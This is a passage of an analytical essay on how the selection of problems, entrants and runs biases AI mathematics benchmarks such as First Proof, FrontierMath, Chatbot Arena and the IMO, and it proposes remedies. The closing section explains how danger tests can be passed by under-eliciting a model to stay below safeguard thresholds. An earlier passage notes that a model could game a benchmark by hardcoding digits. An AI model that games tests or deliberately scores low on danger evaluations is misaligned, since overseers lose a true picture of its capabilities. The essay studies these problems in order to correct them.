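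ProofCouncil's improvement also depends on the counting rule. First Proof announced that it had solved two more problems than in the previous round, but its score rose by three, from six in June to nine in October. The announcement is right only if the June score includes a problem that ProofCouncil never answered. The organisers had said at the time that it would plausibly have solved that problem, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the June score as "six or seven". Either count is defensible, but a plan written in advance could have specified how to score a problem when a provider's service fails.

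First Proof could run older models on the new problems, as CASP does with older programs. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost only $117 in June. If it had scored five again on October's problems, that would have strengthened the case that GPT-6 Astra was better. The organisers could also run GPT-6 Astra ten times, for about $360, to see how much its score varies.

More problems would help most, but they take a lot of human effort. Narrowing the interval around a 70% score to about ten percentage points either side would take roughly 80 problems. At October's ratio of three referees per problem, that would require 240 experts. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. Pooling eight rounds would require fewer people at once, but the models would change several times before the last round.

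### Reusing the problems

After each round, the organisers publish the problems and solutions, so nobody can use them for a blind test again, though developers can still run new systems on them. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom had entered UCLA's system in June, later built a harness called Ansatz and ran it on the June problems in September, without web access. They counted ten passes, whereas UCLA's earlier system had received five.

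The two numbers measure different things. Ansatz used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved eight problems in its first run, then a ninth after the researchers let it continue and forced it to consult on strategy. The tenth pass was for a partial solution. An AI verifier accepted the full solutions, and no expert refereed them. Ansatz completed nine of the October problems by the same kind of check, and Jiang and colleagues state that this score isn't comparable with the referees' scores.

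When AI agents checked their own work, they rejected only three of 831 intermediate claims. A separate AI reviewer examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The 206 weren't a random sample, and the reviewer could be wrong too, but the difference suggests that a developer's own automated grading can be far too lenient.

### Who pays

The organisers had no funding for the first round. They later needed money to pay referees and run outside teams' systems, and some of it came from the companies being tested. Anthropic and OpenAI made unrestricted donations. Google.org, the US defence research agency DARPA and two philanthropic funds supported the third round. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues said they used company donations to create problems and assess solutions, and that none of the money went to the editors or board.

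Because the referees don't know whose proof they are reading, a donor could hardly buy a better grade from them. Donors could more easily influence decisions where the organisers know who is affected, such as which systems are eligible. So far the organisers have been strict about eligibility, in a way that doesn't particularly suit any of their corporate donors.

### Public models only

In the second and third rounds, the organisers accepted only publicly available models. They wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use themselves, and to know exactly what prompts and human help each system had received. Williams told Scientific American that a test meant as a public service had to use public models.

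The rule kept out the systems behind many of the year's most striking announcements and, according to China Science Daily, Google DeepMind's Aletheia. The organisers finished the October tests on the 5th, and the next day OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. First Proof's scores therefore can't confirm or refute claims about the strongest systems at the time. In February, when the organisers had no such rule, OpenAI's internal model appeared to solve about five problems and the public models two, so the gap between internal and public models can be large.

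Excluding unreleased systems hardly matters to a mathematician deciding whether to pay for a subscription, but it is a serious gap for a government trying to find out what AI companies can already do. First Proof could test these systems, as CASP did with AlphaFold 2, by adding a separate category for them. Companies would give the organisers private access to their models, and the organisers would use the same problems, prompt and time limit as for everyone else. They would have to trust the companies not to have staff secretly help. Public models carry the same risk because they also run on company computers, but outsiders can compare their answers with those from the ordinary product.

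## Who chooses the problems, and how their choice biases the result

First Proof's organisers fixed their problems, rules and grading before the test, but a different choice of ten problems might have produced very different scores. Preregistration stops testers from dropping a problem after a bad result, though it doesn't help if the problems were too easy, too hard or too alike from the start.

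### One mathematician's list

Bloom explained his choices for FrontierMath Erdős in unusual detail, which makes it easier to see how they affected the scores. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the benchmark, wanted a selective list because Erdős problems vary widely in importance and difficulty. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), some have become central to entire subfields, while others attracted little attention and turned out to be fairly easy. Bloom himself had criticised people for using his website as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure.

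In August 2026 the site listed 652 open problems. Bloom picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult, which became 68 conjectures in Lean. He chose only problems whose solutions a human could have published in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty and no target for the number of problems. In their paper, Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and expect that any other mathematician would have produced a different list.

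They also admit to a heavy bias towards Bloom's and Erdős's favourite topics. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. For example, {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 3} isn't, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. One new insight might solve all seven, although Bloom would be surprised if it did. If GPT-6 Astra had found such an insight, its score would have risen from 3% to 13%.

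A smaller decision about counting could have had a similar effect. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes one conjecture for each. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so a model would get three points for one theorem, more than GPT-6 Astra's total score of two.

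The 3% is probably lower than GPT-6 Astra's success rate on open Erdős problems in general, because Bloom picked hard ones. The comparison with mathematics as a whole is less clear. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on Erdős problems, so equally hard problems from another field might have produced a lower score. But the article came out before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and the difference between fields may have shrunk since then.

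Requiring a proof in Lean also lowers scores. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the argument used. A model with a $300 budget could find a correct proof that relies on such a theorem and run out of money before formalising it. The Lean requirement may therefore favour problems with elementary solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the conjectures across all of Epoch AI's attempts. Bloom describes its arguments for two of them as elementary and its proof of a third as surprisingly short and elegant, but five solutions are too few to show that the Lean requirement explains this.

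By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. These include the five that GPT-6 Astra solved in Epoch AI's attempts (numbers 1, 74, 126, 548 and 571), and OpenAI's October release solved many of the 17 at once. The resulting 25% counts a problem as solved if anyone solved it, by any means and at any cost, so it isn't a score for any system, but it does show how quickly a list of "difficult" problems can go out of date.

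### Letting the format choose

Testers can rely less on personal taste by using every problem that meets a technical condition. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this when they ran their agent on all 353 Erdős statements available in Lean. But contributors to the Lean collection chose what to formalise, and often included several parts or variants of one problem. These extra statements raise the success rate if they are easy and lower it if they repeat a hard problem. The nine statements the agent resolved came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved.

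Another approach is to use only problems whose solutions a program can check directly. One example is finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had long failed to find one, but a program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in seconds.

HorizonMath, a benchmark of 101 open problems, uses this approach. Some of its problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate to many decimal places. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches the known digits. A match is strong evidence that the formula is right, but not proof. A model could cheat by writing the digits into its formula, so HorizonMath uses another AI model to look for such tricks.

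Epoch AI's own benchmark of this kind, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board of three (Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviewed them. A custom program for each problem, called a verifier, checks proposed solutions.

Most research questions don't fit this format because they ask for a proof that something is always true. In commentary for Epoch AI, Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could qualify but a proof could not. The most famous AI result of 2026 would not have qualified under that rule.

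Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially well suited to problems in this format, in which case a high score would overstate its ability in the rest of mathematics. Romik expected that for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would be fairly short and would mostly be counterexamples and rare objects. But only 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. A test that favours counterexamples could now miss much of what the strongest systems can do.

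The format also lowers scores because some of the problems may have no solution. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates from rough guesses about each problem that 10% to 40% are unsolvable. A perfect system would therefore score between 60% and 90%, and nobody would know when it had solved every solvable problem. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this by letting a model prove or disprove the conjecture.

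First Proof avoids it completely by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. But the organisers also need proofs short enough for referees to read, which excludes longer work. First Proof reported that in October each of the ten problems had at least one correct solution. The set was therefore too easy to show the limits of the systems taken together.

### Removing problems after a solution

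The people who choose the problems can also change their minds once a test is running. The first problem that AI solved on FrontierMath: Open Problems was a conjecture about hypergraphs, which generalise networks by letting one link join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published it in 2019. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, they had tried to prove it then and several times since without success, and Brian rated it "Moderately Interesting", the lowest of the benchmark's four grades. Epoch AI later removed the problem, explaining in its change log that in hindsight it wasn't notable enough.

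The decision to remove the problem is defensible, because the lowest grade now requires a problem to be at least ten years old and this one was seven. But removing a problem after AI has solved it makes AI's record look worse, and people are more likely to find a problem uninteresting once they have seen the solution. It would have been better to keep the problem in the count with a note about its importance.

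Epoch AI hoped that the benchmark would provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. It gives readers a list of problems to count against and shows which ones AI has solved. But readers can't easily work out how often a particular model succeeds, because Epoch AI retires solved problems, doesn't publish percentage scores, and stopped displaying failed attempts on the website in June 2026.

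### Keeping only the problems that models fail

Many organisers try their candidate problems on existing AI models and keep only the ones the models fail. This filtering against models removes easy problems and ones with answers in the literature, but it also distorts comparisons.

Suppose an organiser has 200 candidate problems. An old model has a 60% chance of solving each of the 100 easier ones and a 20% chance of solving each of the 100 harder ones. The organiser runs the old model once and discards the 80 problems it solves, leaving 40 easier problems and 80 harder ones. A new model has an 80% chance of solving each easier problem and a 40% chance of solving each harder one.

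| Model | Average score on all 200 problems | Average score on the 120 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, in the run that the organiser used as a filter | 40% | 0% |
| Old model, run again | 40% | 33% |
| New model | 60% | 53% |

The old model's score rises from 0% to 33% without any improvement in the model. It had failed some of the 120 problems through bad luck, and that luck doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Anyone who compares the new model's 53% with the old model's 0% will think that AI has improved by 53 percentage points, when the real improvement is 20.

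Running the old model again corrects for luck but not for lasting weaknesses. Suppose two equally good models can each solve half of the 200 problems. Each model solves the same problems on every run, but which problems one solves is unrelated to which the other solves. If the organiser keeps only the 100 problems the first model fails, that model will score 0% on them however often it runs, while the second will solve about 50.

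In First Proof's June round, contributors tried their problems on several models, including two settings of ChatGPT 5.5, with a 30-minute limit. Abouzaid and colleagues report that these models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro then solved five in the real test. The organisers hadn't used it to filter the problems because it wasn't available on terms that kept them confidential. It was probably stronger than the earlier models, and it had more time, but part of the gap between zero and five comes from the filtering. The organisers could have measured that part by rerunning the earlier models under the final rules.

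Bloom's list is also mildly filtered, because he considered only problems still open in August. He roughly estimated that AI had already solved three to five problems of similar quality. If he had included them, AI as a whole would have started the test with about 4% to 7% of the list solved. Including them might not have raised the scores of the five models tested, since an unreleased model had produced at least one of those solutions.

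The filter will get stronger when solved problems are removed. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping these problems once their solutions appear in training data, and comparing all models on the rest. Dropping the 17 solved by late October would lower GPT-6 Astra's score from two out of 68 to zero out of 51. Every earlier model would also score zero, so the next model to solve a problem would appear to be the first to solve any. Dropping the problems is still the right way to deal with contamination, provided that readers don't compare the new scores with the old ones.

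### Lists from developers and critics

A developer knows where its system is strong. Suppose a system solves 30% of combinatorics problems and 5% of geometry problems. On a list of 80 combinatorics problems and 20 geometry problems, it will solve 25% on average. On a list of 20 combinatorics problems and 80 geometry problems, it will solve 10%. Both lists contain respectable research problems, and a developer could choose the first without inventing or hiding anything.

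An outside list can help check whether a lab chose easy problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October release includes apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important. That is 18%, about twice OpenAI's rate on the 4,000 problems on its own list. The comparison gives no sign that OpenAI padded its list with easy problems, but the evidence is weak because readers don't know how many of the 500 OpenAI tried or how much computing it used on them.

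A list of problems chosen by critics tends to understate what a system can do. Critics remember the questions that made a system look foolish, and a test made up of those questions almost guarantees a low score. Such a list can still be useful, because one repeatable failure shows that a system has a particular weakness.

### OpenAI and the original FrontierMath

Problem choosers can also have a financial interest in the result. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the original benchmark of that name, with hundreds of new problems from expert mathematicians. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, took the score to mean that o3 would easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's author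 was also alarmed, but later decided that they had read too much into the score.

In January 2025 many people, including some who had written problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, learned that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu replied for Epoch AI that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the time of the o3 announcement, but conceded that it should have pushed harder for openness. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding some of them from OpenAI as a check.

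The verbal promise was weak protection because outsiders couldn't check it. A company can also keep such a promise and still benefit. If its researchers know what the problems are like, they can look for similar training material or choose the version of a model that does best on them.

Holding back problems is a better safeguard, and Epoch AI also did this for Tier 4, its hardest set. *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. If access helped, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28, but a test this small can detect only a very large advantage. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 across two runs. Even if access made no difference, there was about a 7% chance that at least seven of those eight would be among the 28.

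Later scores suggest that access wasn't decisive. On a revised Tier 4 in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder. Access may still have raised GPT-5.5's score. The set can no longer separate the best models, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%.

Epoch AI changed the arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it owns outright and developed with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer it has named. A buyer can privately test as many candidate solutions as it likes. This access is much less worrying than access to answers would be, because the problems are unsolved and a solution that passes a sound verifier is useful wherever it came from. But Epoch AI still earns money from a company whose models it tests.

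### Remedies

The most direct way to keep personal taste out of the selection is to draw problems at random from a public pool. If Bloom had drawn 68 problems at random from the 652 and GPT-6 Astra had solved two, readers could have inferred that its success rate on the whole pool was probably between 1% and 10%, which they can't infer from a list he picked by hand. The organisers would have to announce the method of drawing beforehand, such as using the numbers from a future public lottery. Otherwise they could redraw until they got a set they liked.

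A simple random draw would produce many obscure problems, which Epoch AI wanted to avoid. It would be better for experts to grade the whole pool by importance and difficulty, then draw at random within each grade. Their taste would still affect the grades, but they couldn't choose individual problems.

Testing the whole pool would remove the need for a draw. At $300 a problem, one run on all 652 would cost at most $195,600, less than the about $220,000 Epoch AI spent on GPT-6 Astra across all its attempts. Writing and checking the Lean statements that don't yet exist would be harder.

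A panel can limit one person's influence, but its members need different interests in the result as well as different tastes. Litt admits that he doesn't care for some of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, although he was willing to defer to specialists. Such disagreement helps offset individual taste. To offset bias for or against AI, an organiser could ask a developer, a rival company and a critic to choose 20 problems each, and publish a separate score for each set. If a system solved 40% of its developer's choices and 5% of the critic's, readers would see how much the chooser mattered. Giving each of them a veto would hide this difference and might leave only problems that nobody expected to matter.

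Publishing the rejected problems lets other people test whether the selection biased the result. This is already possible for FrontierMath Erdős, because the problems Bloom passed over are on his website. A sceptic could run GPT-6 Astra on 68 of them for about $20,000, plus the work of formalising them. Organisers who use unpublished problems may not be able to release the rejects, but they can say how many there were and why they dropped them. First Proof disclosed that it had discarded two candidates for its June round after AI models, in preliminary tests, found results in the literature that made them easy.

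First Proof bans contributors who work for AI companies. This removes an obvious motive for favouritism, but it shrinks the supply of experts and may leave a group more sceptical of AI than mathematicians in general. The ban wouldn't have prevented the FrontierMath dispute, which was about who funded the organisers. To prevent that, the organisers would have had to disclose their funder and what it could see before anyone announced a score.

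## How entrants can still select what is seen after the problems are fixed

Even if the problems are chosen fairly, entrants can still test many versions of a system and submit the best, withdraw after a poor run, enter only the contests that suit them, or announce a score they got under their own conditions.

### The best of ten equal versions

If a system solves half of all problems of some kind, its scores on tests of 100 such problems will average 50 but vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 points. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of the system and publishes only the highest score, that score will probably be well above 50.

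The size of the gain depends on k, because the best of k scores is below a given value only if all k scores are. If the scores are independent and each has probability F of being below that value, the best has probability F^k. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s, the best of 10 scores is on average about 1.54s above the true level.

| Versions tested | Average gain of the best score | Best score on the 100-problem test |
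|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 52.8 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 55.8 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 57.7 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 60.0 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 61.2 |

The gain comes entirely from luck, so the winning version would average 50 again on a fresh test. Short tests are the most vulnerable to this effect. On a ten-problem test like First Proof's, a system that averages 4 out of 10 would score about 6.4 on average in the best of ten runs.

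In practice, the versions usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Suppose the true scores of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds errors of the same size. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the version that scores best will look about 22 points better than the average version but really be about 11 points better. Picking it is sensible, but its published score will show about twice the real improvement.

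### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, where a 100-point lead means users prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time. Entrants can't choose the prompts or the voters.

Companies could, however, test several versions of a model privately and see all the scores before choosing which to release on the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked the unreleased models that companies tested on the site under anonymous labels between January and March 2025. They counted 27 from Meta just before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

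Singh and colleagues had no access to those scores, so they couldn't measure what Meta gained. They simulated the effect instead, but their paper reports inconsistent results. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20 variants.

They also ran a small experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

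Arena, as the site's operators now call themselves, replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, and given those margins, the scores of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from this random error.

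Arena's better argument was about the size of the gain. It pointed out that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily picked the spread on which their simulated figures depended. By Arena's analysis, a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and the gain disappears as new votes come in.

The best-of-k calculation supports Arena on this point. The margins in the experiment imply an s of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 22. Arena's figure implies an s of about 5, probably because the scores rest on more votes, which would reduce the gain to about 10. For the best of ten equal variants to gain 100 points, s would have to be 65. Random error can't be that large with thousands of votes, so most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

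Arena considers those real gains a benefit, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". This is fair advice for a company choosing what to release, but less convincing as a defence of the ranking. If one company tests 27 versions and another tests one, the first company's higher score may reflect the number of tries instead of better research. The experiment also suggests that a gain of 10 or 20 points can move a model past several rivals.

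Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they started the study after noticing that the site showed users their model less often than rival models. Arena depends on companies and users trusting its rankings. It said that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested a private variant before their study.

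A company can also test a different model from the one it releases. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on the leaderboard in 2025. Meta had labelled this version "experimental", but many people assumed it was the public model. The public model lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style that voters had liked.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score. Arena also marks any score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. In its first reply, Arena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten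 variants at once.

New votes are a good way to correct a lucky score, because the company can't select them. They work best if the site ignores the old votes. If a score based on 3,000 old votes is 11 points too high and the site adds 2,000 new ones, the combined score will still be about 6.6 points too high.

Companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares each company's results only with that company. Once Arena starts testing a public model, though, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever the result.

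### Wear on a hidden test

Repeated tries were already a problem in the machine-learning contests of the 2010s, including many on the website Kaggle. Organisers kept the test answers secret but let entrants submit many times and gave them a score each time. Entrants could learn a little about the answers from every score. For example, if an entrant changed one answer and the score rose, the new answer had to be right.

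An entrant who can submit repeatedly and see each score can raise their result without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose an entrant submits 200 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half will score slightly above 50% by luck. The entrant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all 200 are slightly better than chance on this test, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined answers will score about 64% on this test, but the entrant would still score 50% on new questions.

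*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed giving entrants less information about their scores. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) explains that the organiser reveals a new score only if it is a statistically significant improvement on the entrant's previous best. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the previous best again. For example, if an entrant's best score is 80% and the organiser requires an improvement of one percentage point, a submission that scores 80.4% leaves the leaderboard unchanged, but a score of 82% appears.

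The random guesser needs to know which sets of guesses scored 51% and which scored 49%, and the Ladder hides most of that. It also hides small genuine improvements, so honest entrants get less useful feedback. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when entrants base each submission on earlier scores, and found that the method worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle contest.

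The protection weakens if one entrant opens many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, to keep the error below ε, the organiser needs an amount of test data roughly proportional to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. If an entrant opened 30 accounts, the organiser would therefore need about 30 times as much data for the same guarantee.

ImageNet, the leading image-recognition test of the time, allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 in five days. One account could have made about 48 in that period under the limit. Baidu apologised in a note added to its research paper, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge*.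 The submission counts don't show how much the team's score benefited.

The benefit of repeated submissions may have been small. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied many Kaggle contests to see whether the practice had made scores on the public test data misleading. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) summarises the result as little evidence of substantial overfitting, which here means adapting models to the quirks of the test. The same paper cites theoretical work showing that this kind of overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet was such a test, with 1,000 categories.

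Researchers often try many settings of a model and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is data set aside for comparing settings. The paper's own study of this related problem found that the extra tuning did not harm performance on new data in about 60% of searches. Some types of model, including neural networks, were much more prone to harm than others.

These results are reassuring about large tests with ordinary entrants. If a system gets 80% of 10,000 questions right, luck moves its score by only about 0.4 percentage points, and picking the best of ten equally good versions raises it by about 0.6. Most entrants were also trying to build useful models, not submitting random guesses. But an entrant has much more to gain from privately repeating a test of AI on research mathematics, which may have only ten problems.

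### Two gold medals in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows how much freedom entrants can have even when the problems are new and nobody can retake the test. Students work on six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved the first five problems. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

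| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement with the IMO | None for grading | Joined a group whose answers IMO coordinators graded |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators, using the students' criteria |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Disclosed help | No tools or internet | A collection of good solutions to maths problems, and general hints |
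| Announcement | Just after the closing ceremony | The following Monday |

The two scores look the same, but Google DeepMind's had better support because the company didn't choose its graders. Partial credit on an Olympiad proof depends on a detailed marking scheme that the IMO doesn't publish. In a discussion of this on a Lean forum weeks before the contest (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Joseph Myers argued that AI companies wanting a proper comparison with students should already have asked the IMO to mark their answers. The difference probably mattered little here, since OpenAI published its proofs, its graders gave full marks on five problems, and its system didn't attempt the sixth.

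Neither announcement came with an outside check on how the system had worked. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, acknowledge that the IMO confirmed the answers but didn't review the system or process behind them. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said it couldn't verify how much computing the AI systems had used, whether a human had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

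The companies also followed different rules on when to announce. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Google DeepMind waited for the IMO's permission. OpenAI said it had spoken to one board member, who had asked it only to wait until after the ceremony. OpenAI had earlier declined an invitation to a version of the contest in Lean, and said nobody had invited it to one in ordinary language. OpenAI announced first and so got most of the attention, for a score that its own graders had awarded.

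*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also includes a post in which Tao imagined changing the rules for a team of six students. The team leader could give them days for each problem, rewrite the questions, allow textbooks and the internet, let them work together, or steer them away from dead ends. The leader could also submit only the best of their six solutions to each problem, or quietly withdraw if none was satisfactory. Tao thought students who might not always win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold under some of these changes.

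The best-of-six rule alone can have that effect. If each student has a 40% chance of solving each problem, one student will average 2.4 problems, or about 17 points. If the leader can recognise a correct solution and the students' chances are independent, the team will solve each problem with probability 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%, and average 5.7 problems, or 40 points.

AI systems often generate several solutions and submit the strongest. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compares such a system to a group of students who pool their work. Google DeepMind disclosed that its system explored several solutions in parallel. This isn't cheating if the customer gets the same system, since the selection is then part of the product, but it makes a comparison with one student misleading. Neither company disclosed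 the cost of the computing in its announcement.

*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* warns that a small addition to a prompt can make a problem far easier. On the fourth problem, even including the number 6 could be a giveaway.

Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose developer hadn't disclosed its methods before the competition. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts this objection but says it matters mainly for comparing AI systems with one another. It argues that almost every high-school student would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao described, so the scores were impressive however the companies got them. The scores do show that an AI system could write correct proofs for five hard problems, but they don't show which company had the better system or whether either could do it again.

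Silent withdrawal is harder to assess because it leaves no trace. The IMO publishes a student's score even if it is zero, but it had no formal rules for AI entrants in 2025. If ten companies each had a 30% chance of gold and only the winners announced their scores, the public would hear of three golds on average and none of the other results.

Outsiders can avoid this bias by running the test themselves. The website MathArena gave the 2025 problems to five public models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and Riehl reports that none produced a completely correct solution. A reader who saw only the two gold medals would have greatly overestimated the AI tools available at the time.

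The rules for AI entrants were tighter in 2026, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu, one of two Chinese companies that announced perfect scores, said the rules banned human help and the IMO's organisers graded the answers. The investor Deedy Das also tried the problems on four leading models and reported 42 out of 42 for each. The Olympiad can therefore no longer tell the best systems apart, however carefully the organisers run it.

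### Remedies for each kind of selection

Organisers can deal with silent withdrawal by requiring entrants to register before the problems are released. Each developer would name the system, the exact version and the number of versions it plans to enter. If it then submitted nothing, the results would show a blank beside its name. Developers could also disclose their methods on the registration form, which would meet Tao's condition that they do so before the contest.

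A declaration works better if extra entries are expensive. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) added a contest for AI models in 2026. IOAI's *AI Model Track* allows one free entry, or two for sponsors, and sets a price of €25,000 for each additional model. A company that isn't a sponsor would pay €225,000 to enter ten models. The leading AI companies could easily afford that, but all the models appear on one leaderboard, so readers could count the entries. The free second entry is harder to justify because it gives sponsors an extra chance to do well.

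Publishing every submission is the most direct remedy for best-of-k selection. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish all private scores permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. As of April 2026, Arena's rules included neither measure. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep unreleased models secret, but Arena could wait until a company releases its chosen model and then publish the scores of the others without naming them. Readers would learn that the winner was the best of 27 and whether it had beaten the rest by two points or by fifty.

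If the organisers run the systems, as First Proof's did from June 2026, entrants can't repeat the real test and discard the bad runs. The organisers can also enforce the time limit and the ban on human help, which the IMO couldn't verify in 2025. A system may still try 100 solutions internally and submit one, but it must do so within the same limits in every run, so the test measures that selection too. Developers can still practise on old problems and pick their best version beforehand, as in CASP, but luck on those problems won't carry over to the new ones.

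This depends on the new problems being unseen, so organisers should use each set only once for official scores, as First Proof does. Organisers who can't find enough new problems could reserve part of the set for a single final run and use the Ladder on the rest.

A developer could satisfy all four conditions in ten contests and still mention only its best result in a press release. The organisers can't prevent that, but anyone who doubted the press release could look up the other nine scores.

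## What governance bodies could require

An AI company announcing a proof wants its model to look capable, but it may want the same model to look less capable in a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A high score on that kind of test can oblige the company to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release. A governance body therefore has to watch for companies that avoid finding successes in these tests, as well as those that hide failures elsewhere.

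### When a low score pays

Elicitation is the effort testers spend on prompts, tools and computing time to bring out the best a model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In one of its invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software around it, higher resource limits and the best of five answers. If a company had to add safeguards once a model scored 60%, it could avoid them by testing only under standard conditions, and the score it published would still be accurate.

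A plan for a danger test has to specify the same things as a plan for testing a marketing claim, but several of the limits are reversed.

| What to fix | Marketing claim | Danger test |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A maximum, so that the company can't buy a success | A minimum, so that the company can't give up early |
| Number of attempts | A maximum | A minimum |
| Model version | The one that customers will use | The one with the fewest safeguards, in case attackers get round them |
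| Stopping rule | No stopping just after a success | No stopping just before one |
| Pass mark | The score that would disprove the claim | The score that would trigger safeguards |

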